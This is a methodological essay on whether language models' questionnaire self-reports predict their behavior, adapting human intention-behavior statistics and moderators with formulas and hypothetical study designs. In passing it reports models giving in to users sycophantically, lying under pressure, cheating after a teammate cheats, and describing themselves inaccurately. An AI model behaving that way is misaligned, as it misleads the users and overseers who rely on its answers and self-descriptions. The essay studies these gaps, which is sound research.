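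*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares how nine models behave when they make decisions, give advice and carry out tasks. A model's profile across 20 tendencies in one setting correlated .76 on average with its profile in another (range .37 to .97). Part of this correlation could come from a profile that all the models share, such as being more careful than impulsive. Questionnaire scores and behavior differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, which is a difference in level, not in rank order.

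A model's questionnaire answers can also be distinctive. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of their five rounds of questionnaires, then had them identify which of the nine models gave each set of answers in the remaining round. The classifiers were right about 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Those trained on English answers recognized up to 78 percent of the Chinese ones. Using only the pattern of items that a model failed to answer, classifiers were right 67 to 78 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38 percent of the items, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

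### Why recognizable models can have uninformative self-reports

A classifier can recognize a model from its answers even if those answers don't show how the model behaves. Any habit that the model repeats and other models don't share is enough, including a preference for high numbers or a reluctance to answer. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, at least within the same type of questionnaire, so bias alone could make models recognizable. The four invented models each have a different pair of means, so anyone who knew the pairs could tell the models apart, but their forward means are still a poor guide to which of them acts more cautiously.

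Stable answers can also fail to predict behavior if training shapes how a model describes itself separately from how it handles requests. Contreras suggests that models learn to present themselves as helpful assistants without learning to act in line with that description. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. If developers differ in how they train self-descriptions, the differences between models' self-report scores will be stable but may have little to do with behavior.

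A third reason is that models may be describing AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest. Such a description can be accurate, but if every model gives the same one, it doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores. Those differences would then come from response bias, the effects of wording, and whatever each model reports correctly about itself. Blandfort and Pawar also found that the predictions were repeatable, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain why the predictions were poor.

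A study could distinguish the first reason from the other two. It would need at least 50 models, equal numbers of forward and reverse items about one specific behavior, and tasks in which the position and label of each option vary. If the trait scores predicted behavior and the mean scores on forward items did not, the main problem would be response bias, and better questionnaires could fix it. If neither predicted behavior, even a well-balanced questionnaire would measure a self-description that has little to do with what the model does.

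## Which human effect sizes keep a meaning for a language model?

Researchers who study language models can use a human effect size in two ways. It can define the statistic they compute from models, and it can give an expected value that an ordinary result should come close to. Psychologists have measured the link between intentions and behavior in at least five ways, and matching each one would require a different study of models.

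| Human statistic | Example in people | What a researcher would need from models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across people | r = .53 between intention and later behavior | Average self-report and behavior for each of many models |
| Share of intenders who don't act | Nearly half, for exercise | Many models, or many runs that each contain an intention and a chance to act |
| Average shortfall | About 10 points in the diary study of exercise and eating | One model, with its prediction and behavior in the same units |
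| Slope within a person | About 9 percent fewer snacks per point of intention | One model under many conditions |
| Effect of an experiment | Intention rises by .66 of a standard deviation, behavior by .36 | One or more models with randomly assigned prompts |

### Correlations depend on the spread of the sample

The correlation of .53 between people's stated intentions and their behavior, measured later, comes from Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), which pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a lower average of .41 across 109 samples and 47,548 people.

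Contreras computed the same kind of correlation across 25 models, but for broad tendencies instead of specific intentions. Even with matching questions, the correlation across models could be lower than the human .53 because models differ less from one another than people do.

Suppose behavior rises with attitude at the same rate in two groups, and other influences scatter behavior equally in both. If people in the second group have more similar attitudes, attitudes account for less of the variation in their behavior and the scatter accounts for more. Let r be the correlation in the first group, and let u be the standard deviation of attitudes in the second group divided by that in the first. If we measure both scores in standard deviations of the first group, the slope is r and the scatter has a variance of 1 − r². In the second group, attitudes contribute r²u² to the variance of behavior,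 so its total variance is 1 − r² + r²u². A correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of attitudes, divided by the standard deviation of behavior:

r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

For Kraus's .38 and a u of .5, this is .19 / √(.856 + .036), or about .20. One extra point of attitude still goes with the same increase in behavior, but the correlation has fallen by almost half. Psychologists call this range restriction. The formula also works when the second group is more varied than the first.

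| Spread relative to the first group (u) | r starts at .38 | r starts at .53 |
|---|---|---|
| .25 | .10 | .15 |
| .5 | .20 | .30 |
| 1 | .38 | .53 |
| 2 | .63 | .78 |

Human samples can have a restricted range too. Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner (2019), in *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, point out that people who sign up for exercise studies probably have stronger intentions to exercise than the general population. Released chatbots may be an even narrower group, since developers train most of them to be helpful, honest and cautious. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, most models favored the same action even when human raters were evenly divided. The correlation across such models could therefore be low even if a one-point difference in self-report predicts as large a difference in behavior as it does in people. Personas can widen the range instead. Including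 both swindlers and auditors may double the spread of self-reports and raise the correlation to .63, from the .38 that ordinary prompts would have given.

Using the formula to convert a correlation across models into its human equivalent would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that both groups have the same slope and scatter, and we don't know whether they do. The spread of raw scores is also a poor guide to u, because Meyer and colleagues found that most of the variation between models' questionnaire scores was response bias. The formula is still useful for checking how much of the gap between two correlations a difference in spread alone could explain.

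### Does a model correlation of .40 match the human figure?

Kocielnik and colleagues reported an average within-model correlation of .40 between self-report and behavior in the same session. They compared this with a human meta-analytic figure of about .47 and concluded that the models had reached the human level. They describe their averages as directly comparable to the human ones.

Each point in the human correlations is a different person, whereas each point in a model's correlation is one of 54 conditions given to that same model, half for each of two opposing policies. The equivalent human study would question one person 54 times, half the time about using independent judgment and half about deferring to others, and give her the task immediately after each questionnaire. Her correlation would mostly reflect whether she acted differently after the two kinds of questionnaire, as the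 models' correlations did in three of the four tasks.

The level of analysis can make a large difference even with the same participants. Among Hagger's students, the correlation was .40 across people but .66 across one person's behaviors. The models' correlation was .40, so they would look as consistent as people against the first figure and much less consistent against the second, though neither is an ideal benchmark.

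The average correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. It is .40 without the implicit bias task and .25 with it. Leaving that task out is reasonable, because the theory of planned behavior concerns deliberate actions and the researchers included the task to test the theory's limits. But the human range they give, .25 to .50, is wide enough to include both averages. Individual models varied far more, with average correlations over all four tasks ranging from −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

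A model and a group of people can also have equal correlations when the slope or the scatter differs. On the seven-point scale, a model's intention ratings had an average standard deviation of .51 across the ordinary settings. Suppose people's ratings on the same scale had a standard deviation of 1.5. If we reduced it to .51 and kept the slope and scatter the same, their correlation would fall from .47 to about .18. A model with a correlation of .40 would therefore have a steeper slope than people, or less scatter, even though its correlation is close to their original .47.

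The between-model slopes are this study's closest counterparts to the human benchmark. With the specific questionnaires and ordinary settings, only the slope for intention in the card game (.24) was statistically distinguishable from zero. The slope for attitude in the honesty task was .14, with a confidence interval from −.40 to .67, so the data are compatible with no relation between models or with a strong one. These slopes give little support to Kocielnik and colleagues' suggestion that self-reports could help people choose between models.

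Human correlations may still be useful as a rough yardstick. They help readers judge whether a correlation of .40 is large, and correlations are calculated the same way whatever the unit of observation. Decades of human research also suggest how closely answers to a short questionnaire can match behavior under good conditions. If a model's self-reports correlated only .05 with its behavior in the same conversation, the human figures would be a reason to suspect a problem with the questionnaire, the task or the model.

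Comparing patterns is safer than comparing single correlations. In people, intentions to perform a specific behavior predict it better than broad personality traits do, with correlations of about .47 against rarely more than .20. The models showed the same order. The human correlations are all calculated across people and the model correlations across conditions, so the difference between people and conditions matters less when comparing the two patterns, although the use of two policies exaggerated the advantage of specific questions in the models. The human figure of .47 can't serve as a passing score for a model, because a researcher could push the model's correlation above it by writing more extreme personas, without making its ordinary self-reports more accurate.

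### How many intenders fail to act?

A correlation doesn't show how many people failed to do what they intended, so Sheeran sorted people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that most of the mismatch came from people who intended to act but didn't. Across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47 percent of those who intended to act did not (Prestwich and colleagues, 2015).

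*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants. A later update covered 25 samples and 29,600 people.

| Group | Ten studies | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be active and succeeded | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to be active and failed | 36% | 33.0% |
| Were active without intending to be | 2% | 4.2% |
| Neither intended to be active nor were | 21% | 26.0% |
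| **Share of intenders who failed** | 46% | 47.6% |

The groups don't add up to exactly 100 percent, probably because the researchers pooled each one separately. For the first set of studies, 36 divided by the sum of 36 and 42 is 46 percent, although the abstract also gives the gap as 48 percent. The update barely changed the estimate.

*From Intention to Enactment*, a study of 1,670 students, counted anyone with an average intention of at least 4.0 as an intender and found that 35 percent of intenders were inactive. A different threshold would have put different students in the group and could have changed that percentage.

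We can't use the correlation alone to work out what share of people fail to act on their intentions. Rebar and colleagues simulated two groups in which intention and behavior correlated at .49. When both scores followed bell curves, 16 percent of people had high intentions but low activity. When the scores had the lopsided distributions typical of exercise studies, 30 percent did. A model and a human sample could therefore have the same correlation even if one fails to follow through almost twice as often as the other.

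To find this share for a model, a researcher needs cases in which an intention and an action belong together. In the earlier example, the model said in 90 of 100 sessions that it would admit an error, and it did admit one in 60 of 100 other sessions. If the researcher pairs these sessions at random, she can expect about 54 of the 90 "yes" answers to be paired with an admission and 36 with a failure to admit. The share of intenders who fail is then 40 percent, which is just the failure rate in the task and would be the expected result even if the model had said "yes" in only ten sessions.

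Putting the question and the task in one session solves the pairing problem but brings back the risk of priming. Counting models instead of runs is closer to the human statistic, but the researcher then needs many models and has to decide how often a model must act to count as having acted.

### Sixty percent of people and 60 percent of runs

Suppose that 100 people say they value honesty, each finds a lost wallet, and 60 return it. Perhaps 60 of them always return wallets and 40 never do, or perhaps each of the 100 returns a wallet 60 percent of the time. We would need a second test to tell which is true. If everyone found another wallet, 60 people would return both in the first case and about 36 in the second.

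If one model acts honestly in 60 of 100 separate runs of the same prompt, the 60 percent is an estimate of its chance of acting honestly on that prompt. For people, it is an estimate of the share of a population that would act honestly on one occasion. An employer might be able to identify the honest people in advance and hire them, but nobody could identify the honest runs in advance, because every run uses the same weights and the same text.

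Across many prompts, a model can resemble either group. It may act honestly in 60 percent of runs on every prompt, or it may always be honest on 60 percent of the prompts and never on the rest. A user who sends the same prompt five separate times will almost certainly get at least one honest response from the first kind of model, since the chance of five failures is .4⁵, or about 1 percent. If the second kind fails on that prompt, asking again doesn't help.

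A researcher can tell these cases apart by running each prompt several times and calculating the share of the variance that is between prompts. This share is close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. Human studies need to test each person repeatedly for the same reason. Nearly half of people who intend to exercise fail to do so, but this finding doesn't establish whether the same people fail every month or most people fail in some months.

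### Shortfalls and slopes in ordinary units

Jekauc and colleagues object that researchers usually describe the gap between intention and behavior as something that happens within a person, but measure it by comparing people. Neither the variation in behavior that intentions leave unexplained nor the share of people who fail to act on their intentions describes any one individual. They propose to treat the gap as the difference between what a person intends and does, and to follow it over time.

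For this to work, the intention and the behavior have to match in target, action, context and time. An intention to "exercise regularly" over six months doesn't match the number of minutes someone exercised last week. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then recording whether they go.

The shortfall between intention and behavior is the human statistic that transfers most directly to a language model. For example, a researcher can ask a model how many times out of 100 it would tell a user about a particular error, then run the task 100 times. If the model answers 80 and reports the error 60 times, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. This requires only one model, and the researcher could compare the result with people's shortfall on the same task without using a standard deviation. The method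 doesn't work with the usual rating scales, because nobody can subtract a 60 percent rate of behavior from an intention of 6 out of 7.

Averaging can hide large errors when they run in opposite directions. In the hypothetical study of typos, code bugs and drug doses, the model reported typos 20 points more often than it predicted, bugs 50 points less often and doses 30 points less often. The average shortfall is 20 points, although the predictions were off by an average of 33 points.

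A shortfall also means something different when the self-report comes from another session. Sheeran and Webb define an intention as an instruction that people give themselves, so a person who misses Friday's class has failed to carry out an instruction. A model that never received its earlier answer had no instruction to carry out, and its 20-point shortfall measures the error of a forecast. If the answer stays in the conversation, the shortfall is closer to a person's, but the result then applies only to models that have just answered such a question.

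Slopes within a person also have a direct counterpart in a language model, if the researcher measures the model under many conditions. The advantage of a slope in ordinary units over a correlation is that it needn't change when the spread of scores does. In the derivation of the range restriction formula, the slope stayed the same while the correlation fell. A researcher could therefore compare how much behavior changes per scale point in a model and in a person, if both use the scale in the same way. Standardized slopes, such as those from Kocielnik and colleagues, lack this advantage because they depend on the spread of both scores.

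The slope can still depend on why the self-report changed. A snacker's intention may weaken because of stress or a party invitation, whereas a model's rating may change because a researcher reworded the system prompt. These causes could affect behavior by different amounts even when they change the self-report by the same amount.

### What happens when an experiment changes intentions?

The best human evidence on causes comes from experiments. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The effects are in d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The treatments raised intentions by .66 and behavior by .36.

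The two averages agree well, although Sheeran and Webb cite this result as evidence that a correlation can't be used to predict how much behavior will change when intentions do. If the .53 were the slope of a straight line from cause to effect, a rise of .66 in intention would raise behavior by .66 × .53, or .35. The agreement is weaker in Rhodes and Dickau's physical activity experiments, where a rise of .45 in intention would raise behavior by .24 instead of the .15 mentioned earlier.

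*Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found average effects of .64 on intention and .41 on behavior. The effect on behavior was .59 for healthy eating but .29 for physical activity. Many of the programs also taught people to plan their actions or monitor their own behavior, which could help someone whose intention never changed. The effect on behavior therefore doesn't come only from stronger intentions.

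Researchers can run such experiments on models too, but the results are hard to compare with Webb and Sheeran's d. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated d for the difference between their two policies.

| Task | Change in attitude rating (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.92 | 7.50 |
| Card game | 1.61 | 2.86 |
| Honesty | 4.67 | 2.28 |
| Implicit bias | 2.98 | 0.73 |

The figure of 7.50 is about 20 times the average human effect on behavior, but this doesn't mean models are 20 times easier to influence. In the human experiments, the standard deviation includes all the lasting differences among people. Here it includes only the variation among slightly different settings of one model, which can be very small. If a prompt raises honest behavior from 50 to 60 percent, d is 5 when the standard deviation is 2 points and 0.5 when it is 20 points.

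These values are also averages of absolute sizes, so they omit the direction of the change. For honesty, some models moved one way and some the other, and the average behavior across models was the same under both policies. The two ratings are about different policies, so they don't measure a change in one intention. A rating of 5 for deferring to others, after a rating of 6 for independent judgment, doesn't mean the model's intention to be independent has weakened.

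A closer match to the human experiments would keep the question fixed and randomly assign a text meant to strengthen the intention, such as an argument for admitting errors. Some sessions with each text would measure the intention and others the behavior, and the researcher would report both changes in percentage points. The text should not simply instruct the model to admit errors, because the change in behavior would then show that the model follows instructions, whatever its stated intention.

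### Why a human average is not a forecast for models

All five statistics can be defined for a language model, as long as the researcher names the unit and measures both scores for it. But human averages may not predict a model's results. We can use an average from past human studies to predict the result of a new one because the new participants resemble the earlier ones and have similar reasons for failing to act. Neither condition clearly holds for a model.

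Sheeran and Webb attribute the human gap between intentions and behavior partly to people forgetting, missing opportunities, putting things off or giving in to temptation. In one experiment they describe, 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intention after five seconds, and 24 percent did when their attention was divided. A model either has its stated intention in the prompt or has no access to it, and neither resembles a person who sometimes forgets. If a model also failed to carry out 47 percent of its stated intentions, we could infer nothing about the cause from the match with the human figure.

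People and models may also fail in different directions. In the exercise studies, far more people intended to exercise and didn't than exercised without intending to, partly because doing nothing is the default. For a model, the unwanted behavior can be the default. In the sycophancy task, the models gave in to users on 55 percent of the dilemmas when no questionnaire came first. A model that says it doesn't intend to give in, and then does, is like a person who exercises without intending to, and such people made up only 2 percent of participants in the first exercise meta-analysis.

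Human averages don't reliably predict results even for a new human behavior, as the difference between healthy eating and physical activity shows. To judge whether a model's shortfall or correlation is unusual, a researcher needs results from many other models given the same questions, tasks and session structure.

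## Which human moderators keep a meaning for a single model?

After Wicker's review, many psychologists moved from asking whether attitudes predict behavior to asking when they do. They looked for moderators, which are variables that the strength of the relation depends on. Certainty is one, because people who are sure of an attitude tend to act on it more than people who have doubts. A researcher studying only one model can't compare sure people with doubtful ones. Whether a moderator still has meaning for a single model depends on what it describes, which may be the measurement, a particular attitude, the situation or the person.

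Kraus expressed the size of each moderator as q, the difference between two correlations after Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

q = z₁ − z₂

For example, correlations of .53 and .20 become .59 and .20, so q is .39. The table shows each q as a pair of correlations, assuming the two groups lie equally far above and below Kraus's average of .38.

| Moderator | q | The two correlations | Property of | Where it can vary in models |
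|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude question as specific as the behavior | .47 | .56 and .16 | Measurement | Within one model |
| Self-reported instead of observed behavior | .22 | .47 and .28 | Measurement | Within one model |
| Certainty, stability, accessibility, direct experience, agreement between feelings and beliefs (mean) | .39 | .53 and .20 | A particular attitude | Across one model's attitudes, or between models |
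| Control over the behavior | – | – | Situation | Within one model |
| Self-monitoring | .29 | .50 and .25 | Person | Between models or personas |
| Participants who are not students | .17 | .45 and .30 | Person | Between models or personas |

### Matching the question to the act

A woman can approve of birth control but never take the pill, perhaps because she prefers another method. In *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) followed 244 married women in the American Midwest for two years. Frymier and Nadler list the correlations between four of the women's attitudes and their use of the pill over those two years.

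| Attitude toward | r |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .083 |
| Birth control pills | .323 |
| Using birth control pills | .525 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .572 |

The women and their behavior are the same in every row, so only the question can explain the increase. In 1977, Ajzen and Fishbein had proposed the underlying rule, now usually called the compatibility principle, that an attitude predicts an act best when the question and the act match in action, target, context and time. In their review of more than 100 studies, the highest correlations came from studies that measured attitude and behavior at the same level of detail. *Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women, found the same pattern for intentions.

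The principle is easy to apply to a model. In the hypothetical study of honesty, researchers could replace a question about errors in general with one about telling the user (action) about a wrong drug dose (target) in a chat with a nurse (context) in the same reply (time). Time has the weakest counterpart in a model. Davidson and Jaccard found a weaker relation between attitudes and behavior after two years than after one, and also when attitudes had changed during the first year. But a model with fixed weights has the same dispositions a year later, so the closest equivalent to a delay is a longer conversation or a new version of the model.

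Researchers can test the principle on one model by asking about the same behavior at several levels of detail and comparing the within-model correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues compared specific questions with the Big Five and found a difference in the expected direction, though their use of two policies exaggerated it. In a cleaner test, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items instead of a description, and the correlation rose in eight of the nine sets of tests, including from .06 to .43 for factual knowledge and from .08 to .20 for lying under pressure. In tests where the model acts as an agent over many steps, it could see only the opening of the task, so even the more specific question didn't match the whole context.

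The compatibility principle therefore seems to hold within a model. But more detail also improved models' predictions about AI agents in general, so a more specific question may only help a model predict what most AI systems would do.

Kraus's other measurement moderator, self-reported behavior, can also be tested on one model. A researcher could ask the model after a task whether it had admitted its error, then check the transcript. If its report fits the attitude it stated earlier better than the transcript does, a response bias may have affected both answers. Contreras, Kocielnik and Blandfort all scored what the models did, so their results can't be used to estimate how large this difference would be.

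### Averaging over many acts

A general attitude can predict behavior well if the measure of behavior is general too. Someone who cares about the environment may recycle but drive to work, while someone equally concerned does the opposite. Fishbein and Ajzen showed in 1974 that attitudes toward religion predicted single religious acts poorly but predicted an index of 100 such acts well. In 1979 Epstein found that people's behavior on one day did not predict their behavior on another day well, but that averages over a couple of weeks were much more stable. Ajzen (2012), in *Attitudes and Persuasion*, likewise links broad dispositions to general patterns of behavior.

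The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k acts, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

reliability = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If single acts correlate with each other at .10, the average of 20 acts has a reliability of 2 / 2.9, or .69. An attitude that correlates .15 with each act then correlates .15 × √(.69 / .10), or .39, with the average. The formula assumes that every act measures the tendency equally well and that the acts' errors are unrelated.

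With models, a researcher can repeat the same scenario, which reduces error from chance, or add new ones, which also reduces error from how each model reacts to particular scenarios. Suppose she wants to compare how honest several models are in general. Averaged across models, the scenarios are equally tempting, but each model is more honest in some than in others. Single runs have a total variance of 100, of which 10 comes from differences in the models' general honesty, 60 from their reactions to particular scenarios and 30 from chance.

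| Runs per model | Error from scenarios | Error from chance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1 scenario | 60 | 30 | .10 |
| 20 runs of 1 scenario | 60 | 1.5 | .14 |
| 1 run of each of 20 scenarios | 3 | 1.5 | .69 |

Twenty runs of one scenario make her nearly certain how each model handles that scenario but hardly improve her measure of general honesty. Each source of error shrinks only when she samples more of that source, as with wordings in Messing's formula. Changing the model, temperature or scoring method requires a new design, and more runs of the old one don't help. Lin suggests that researchers could repeat a prompt until the 95 percent confidence interval for the average is within 0.2 of a point on a five-point scale, but the interval would still describe only that prompt.

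If she wants to know in which scenarios one model is honest, the variance of 60 between scenarios is no longer error. A single run then has a reliability of 60 / 90, or .67, and the average of 20 runs has a reliability of .98. Averaging over scenarios would remove the differences she is trying to predict.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend, shows how much the number of runs needed for a reliable measurement can vary. In one dataset, 83.8 percent of the variance lay between combinations of model and question, so one run had a reliability of .84 and five runs had .96. In another dataset, five runs had a reliability of only .27 for five prompts given to Gemini. The best estimate was 56 runs to reach .80, but the data were too sparse to settle the number. If a researcher doesn't separate the sources of variation, chance can be mistaken for an effect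 of wording. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to changes in prompts, treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

One model's averages on one tendency give only a single data point, so the researcher needs another source of variation, such as 30 tendencies with 20 scenarios each, or 30 personas. She could then calculate the correlation using averages over one, five and 20 scenarios and check whether it grows as the formula predicts. No published study of models' self-reports appears to have done this. Averaging also can't create a relation where none exists. In the study by Contreras, for example, self-reports were repeatable but uninformative.

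### Certainty, stability and experience

During a housing shortage at Cornell University in the 1970s, some new students spent their first weeks on cots in dormitory lounges, while others moved straight into permanent rooms and only heard about the problem. Regan and Fazio (1977) asked both groups what they thought of the shortage and offered them ways to act, such as signing a petition or joining a committee. The groups had similar attitudes. Attitude and action correlated at .42 among students who had slept in the lounges and at .04 among the others, a difference of q = .41.

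Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. In each, people formed an attitude toward something new, such as a puzzle or a proposed university exam, and then had a chance to act on it. Attitudes and behavior correlated .52 on average. They describe two ways an attitude can come to guide behavior. It can be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind quickly when the person has to act, or it can be stable because the person reaches the same judgment again from the same information. Accessibility and stability were almost uncorrelated (.06).

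They tested each moderator across conditions from all the studies, and then within each research report that had at least three conditions.

| Moderator | Across all studies | Within reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | .63 | .66 |
| Repeated expression of the attitude | .22 | .24 |
| Certainty | .22 (not significant) | .44 |
| Accessibility | .15 (not significant) | .40 |
| Direct experience | −.25 | .83 |

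The effect of direct experience changes sign, much as the relation between speed and mistakes does among typists. People who handled an object freely usually got mixed information about it, which weakens the relation between attitude and behavior. When Glasman and Albarracín controlled for this and other differences between studies, the effect across studies became positive. So a moderator's effect, like a correlation, can depend on the level of analysis. Even in the right-hand column, each case is a group of participants rather than an individual.

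Researchers typically test certainty as a moderator in people by asking many of them about one attitude, dividing them into a more certain and a less certain group, and calculating the attitude-behavior correlation in each. A single model would be one data point in one group, so neither correlation could be calculated and q would be undefined.

A model has many attitudes, so a researcher can sort those instead of people. She could ask the model about 200 tendencies, measure how certain it is of each answer, and test each tendency in matching tasks. If self-report and behavior correlate more strongly across the 100 most certain answers than across the rest, certainty moderates the relation between them within this model. Slama and colleagues already compare models' preferences among many entities with later behavior, and a similar study could add a measure of certainty.

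With n attitudes in each half, the standard error of q is √[2 / (n − 3)], so she needs about 106 in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a q of .39, or more if the attitudes overlap. Taubenfeld and colleagues used 155 statements, so a study of this size is realistic.

Answers given with more certainty are also likely to be more extreme, and the wider spread of self-reports could raise the correlation by itself. Comparing how far the model's predictions are from its actual behavior in each half would help rule this out. The researcher should also check whether another model's certainty works just as well, since some questions may have more predictable answers. Even a clear result would differ in meaning from Kraus's, because his q compares people who hold an attitude with different degrees of certainty, while the researcher's compares attitudes on different subjects.

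Measuring certainty is difficult too. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model choose between two options mixes its genuine preferences with other influences. A model with no preference still has to pick one, so an option to decline would help separate weak attitudes from strong ones. Asking for a confidence rating can also change the attitude itself. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models answered questions and then faced attempts to persuade them. Having them rate their confidence when they answered made them less resistant in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. People usually become more resistant when they express an attitude repeatedly, although that isn't the same as rating their confidence in it. The models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, but the result is a reason to measure certainty in separate sessions, or from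 the probabilities a model gives to its answers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* can't show whether less consistent preferences predict behavior less accurately, because the fitted rankings predicted at least 88.9 percent of new choices for every model and subject.

Accessibility is harder to apply to a single model, because psychologists measure it by how quickly people answer, and a model's speed depends mainly on the length of its response and the hardware. The nearest equivalent may be whether an earlier answer is still in the prompt. The same-session results of Kocielnik and colleagues can't isolate the earlier answer's effect, because the questionnaire's wording stays in the prompt too.

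To test the effect of direct experience, a researcher could question a model about a task after it has attempted the task several times, then compare its answers with those it gives after reading a transcript of another model's attempts. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the information would matter more than whose experience it was, since an outside model made better use of the same behavioral records. But reading a record differs from doing the task, and no published study appears to have compared the two.

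### Control and social pressure

People can fail to act on an intention because they lack the time, money or skill. In the theory of planned behavior, perceived behavioral control is how much control a person believes they have over the behavior. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, tested it as a moderator in 39 studies of health behavior with 13,121 participants. A rise of one standard deviation in intention went with a rise of .42 in behavior for people one standard deviation below average in perceived control, and .56 for people one standard deviation above average. Perceived control did not significantly change how strongly attitudes or social norms were related to intentions.

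The moderating effect was .101 in studies where ratings covered enough of the scale, but about zero (−.006) where most people gave high ratings of intention or control. A researcher whose model always rates its control at 6 or 7 could therefore miss a real effect.

These comparisons are between people, but control also differs between situations. Davidson and Jaccard studied both having a child and using the pill, and found that intentions predicted behavior less well when events outside a woman's control could intervene. A researcher can easily vary control for a model. Suppose the model says it would report a suspicious payment. The researcher can give it a reporting tool that works the first time in some sessions and needs ten attempts in others. In randomly chosen sessions, she can also include a text that strengthens the intention to report. If the text increases reporting by 20 percentage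 points with the easy tool and 5 with the difficult one, control moderates the effect of the text within that model.

Psychologists usually rely on perceived control because actual control is hard to measure. With a model, a researcher can vary how well a tool works separately from what the prompt says about it, and find out which matters. Kocielnik and colleagues measured perceived control but used it to predict behavior directly, so they did not test whether it changes the link between intention and behavior.

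Social pressure can vary within one model in the same way. Vaid's experiments showed that cheating can become far more common after a teammate cheats and the cheat is accepted. To test whether such pressure weakens the relation between self-report and behavior, a researcher would also have to measure self-reports and compare the relation with and without the teammate's cheat.

Other features of a situation may matter too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, every model appeared to value the environment highly when answering one-off questions. Estimates were much lower in games, where the models had to weigh the environment against payoffs and other players' choices. This is a difference in level, so the models could still have ranked in the same order in both settings.

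### Self-monitoring

Self-monitoring is a personality trait that describes how much someone adjusts their behavior to suit the people around them. A high self-monitor who dislikes a policy may still praise it among its supporters. Kraus's q of .29 is consistent with attitude-behavior correlations of .50 for people low in the trait and .25 for people high in it.

Sorting a model's attitudes doesn't help here, because a general trait has one value for the whole model. The researcher could measure how much the model adapts to its audience on each topic, and it might adapt more on politics than on arithmetic. But this would be a property of the topics and would no longer distinguish between kinds of respondents.

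With many models, a researcher could calculate how closely each one's self-reports track its behavior, then test whether models that adapt more to their audience have weaker correlations. Kocielnik's 11 models differed widely in how closely the two matched, but 11 is too few for this test, because a correlation across them would have to exceed about .60 to be statistically significant. Adaptation and consistency would also have to be measured with different tasks. Giving in to a user is a form of adapting to an audience, so if sycophancy tasks measured both, models that adapt more would score as less consistent by construction.

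Researchers could use personas to test self-monitoring as a moderator within one model. Half the personas would describe people who say the same thing in any company, and half would describe people who adapt to the company they are in. The researchers would then compare how well self-reports predict behavior across scenarios in the two groups. The result would show whether the model can play both kinds of character, but not which kind the ordinary assistant resembles. A persona may also change self-reports without making them better predictors of behavior, as in Kocielnik's study. There appears to be no published test of self-monitoring as a moderator, either between models or between personas.

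Researchers have studied differences in capability more closely. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. If strong attitudes guide behavior in models as they do in people, more capable models' self-reports should also predict their behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in frontier models, but they tested different behaviors, and only three of their models were at the frontier.
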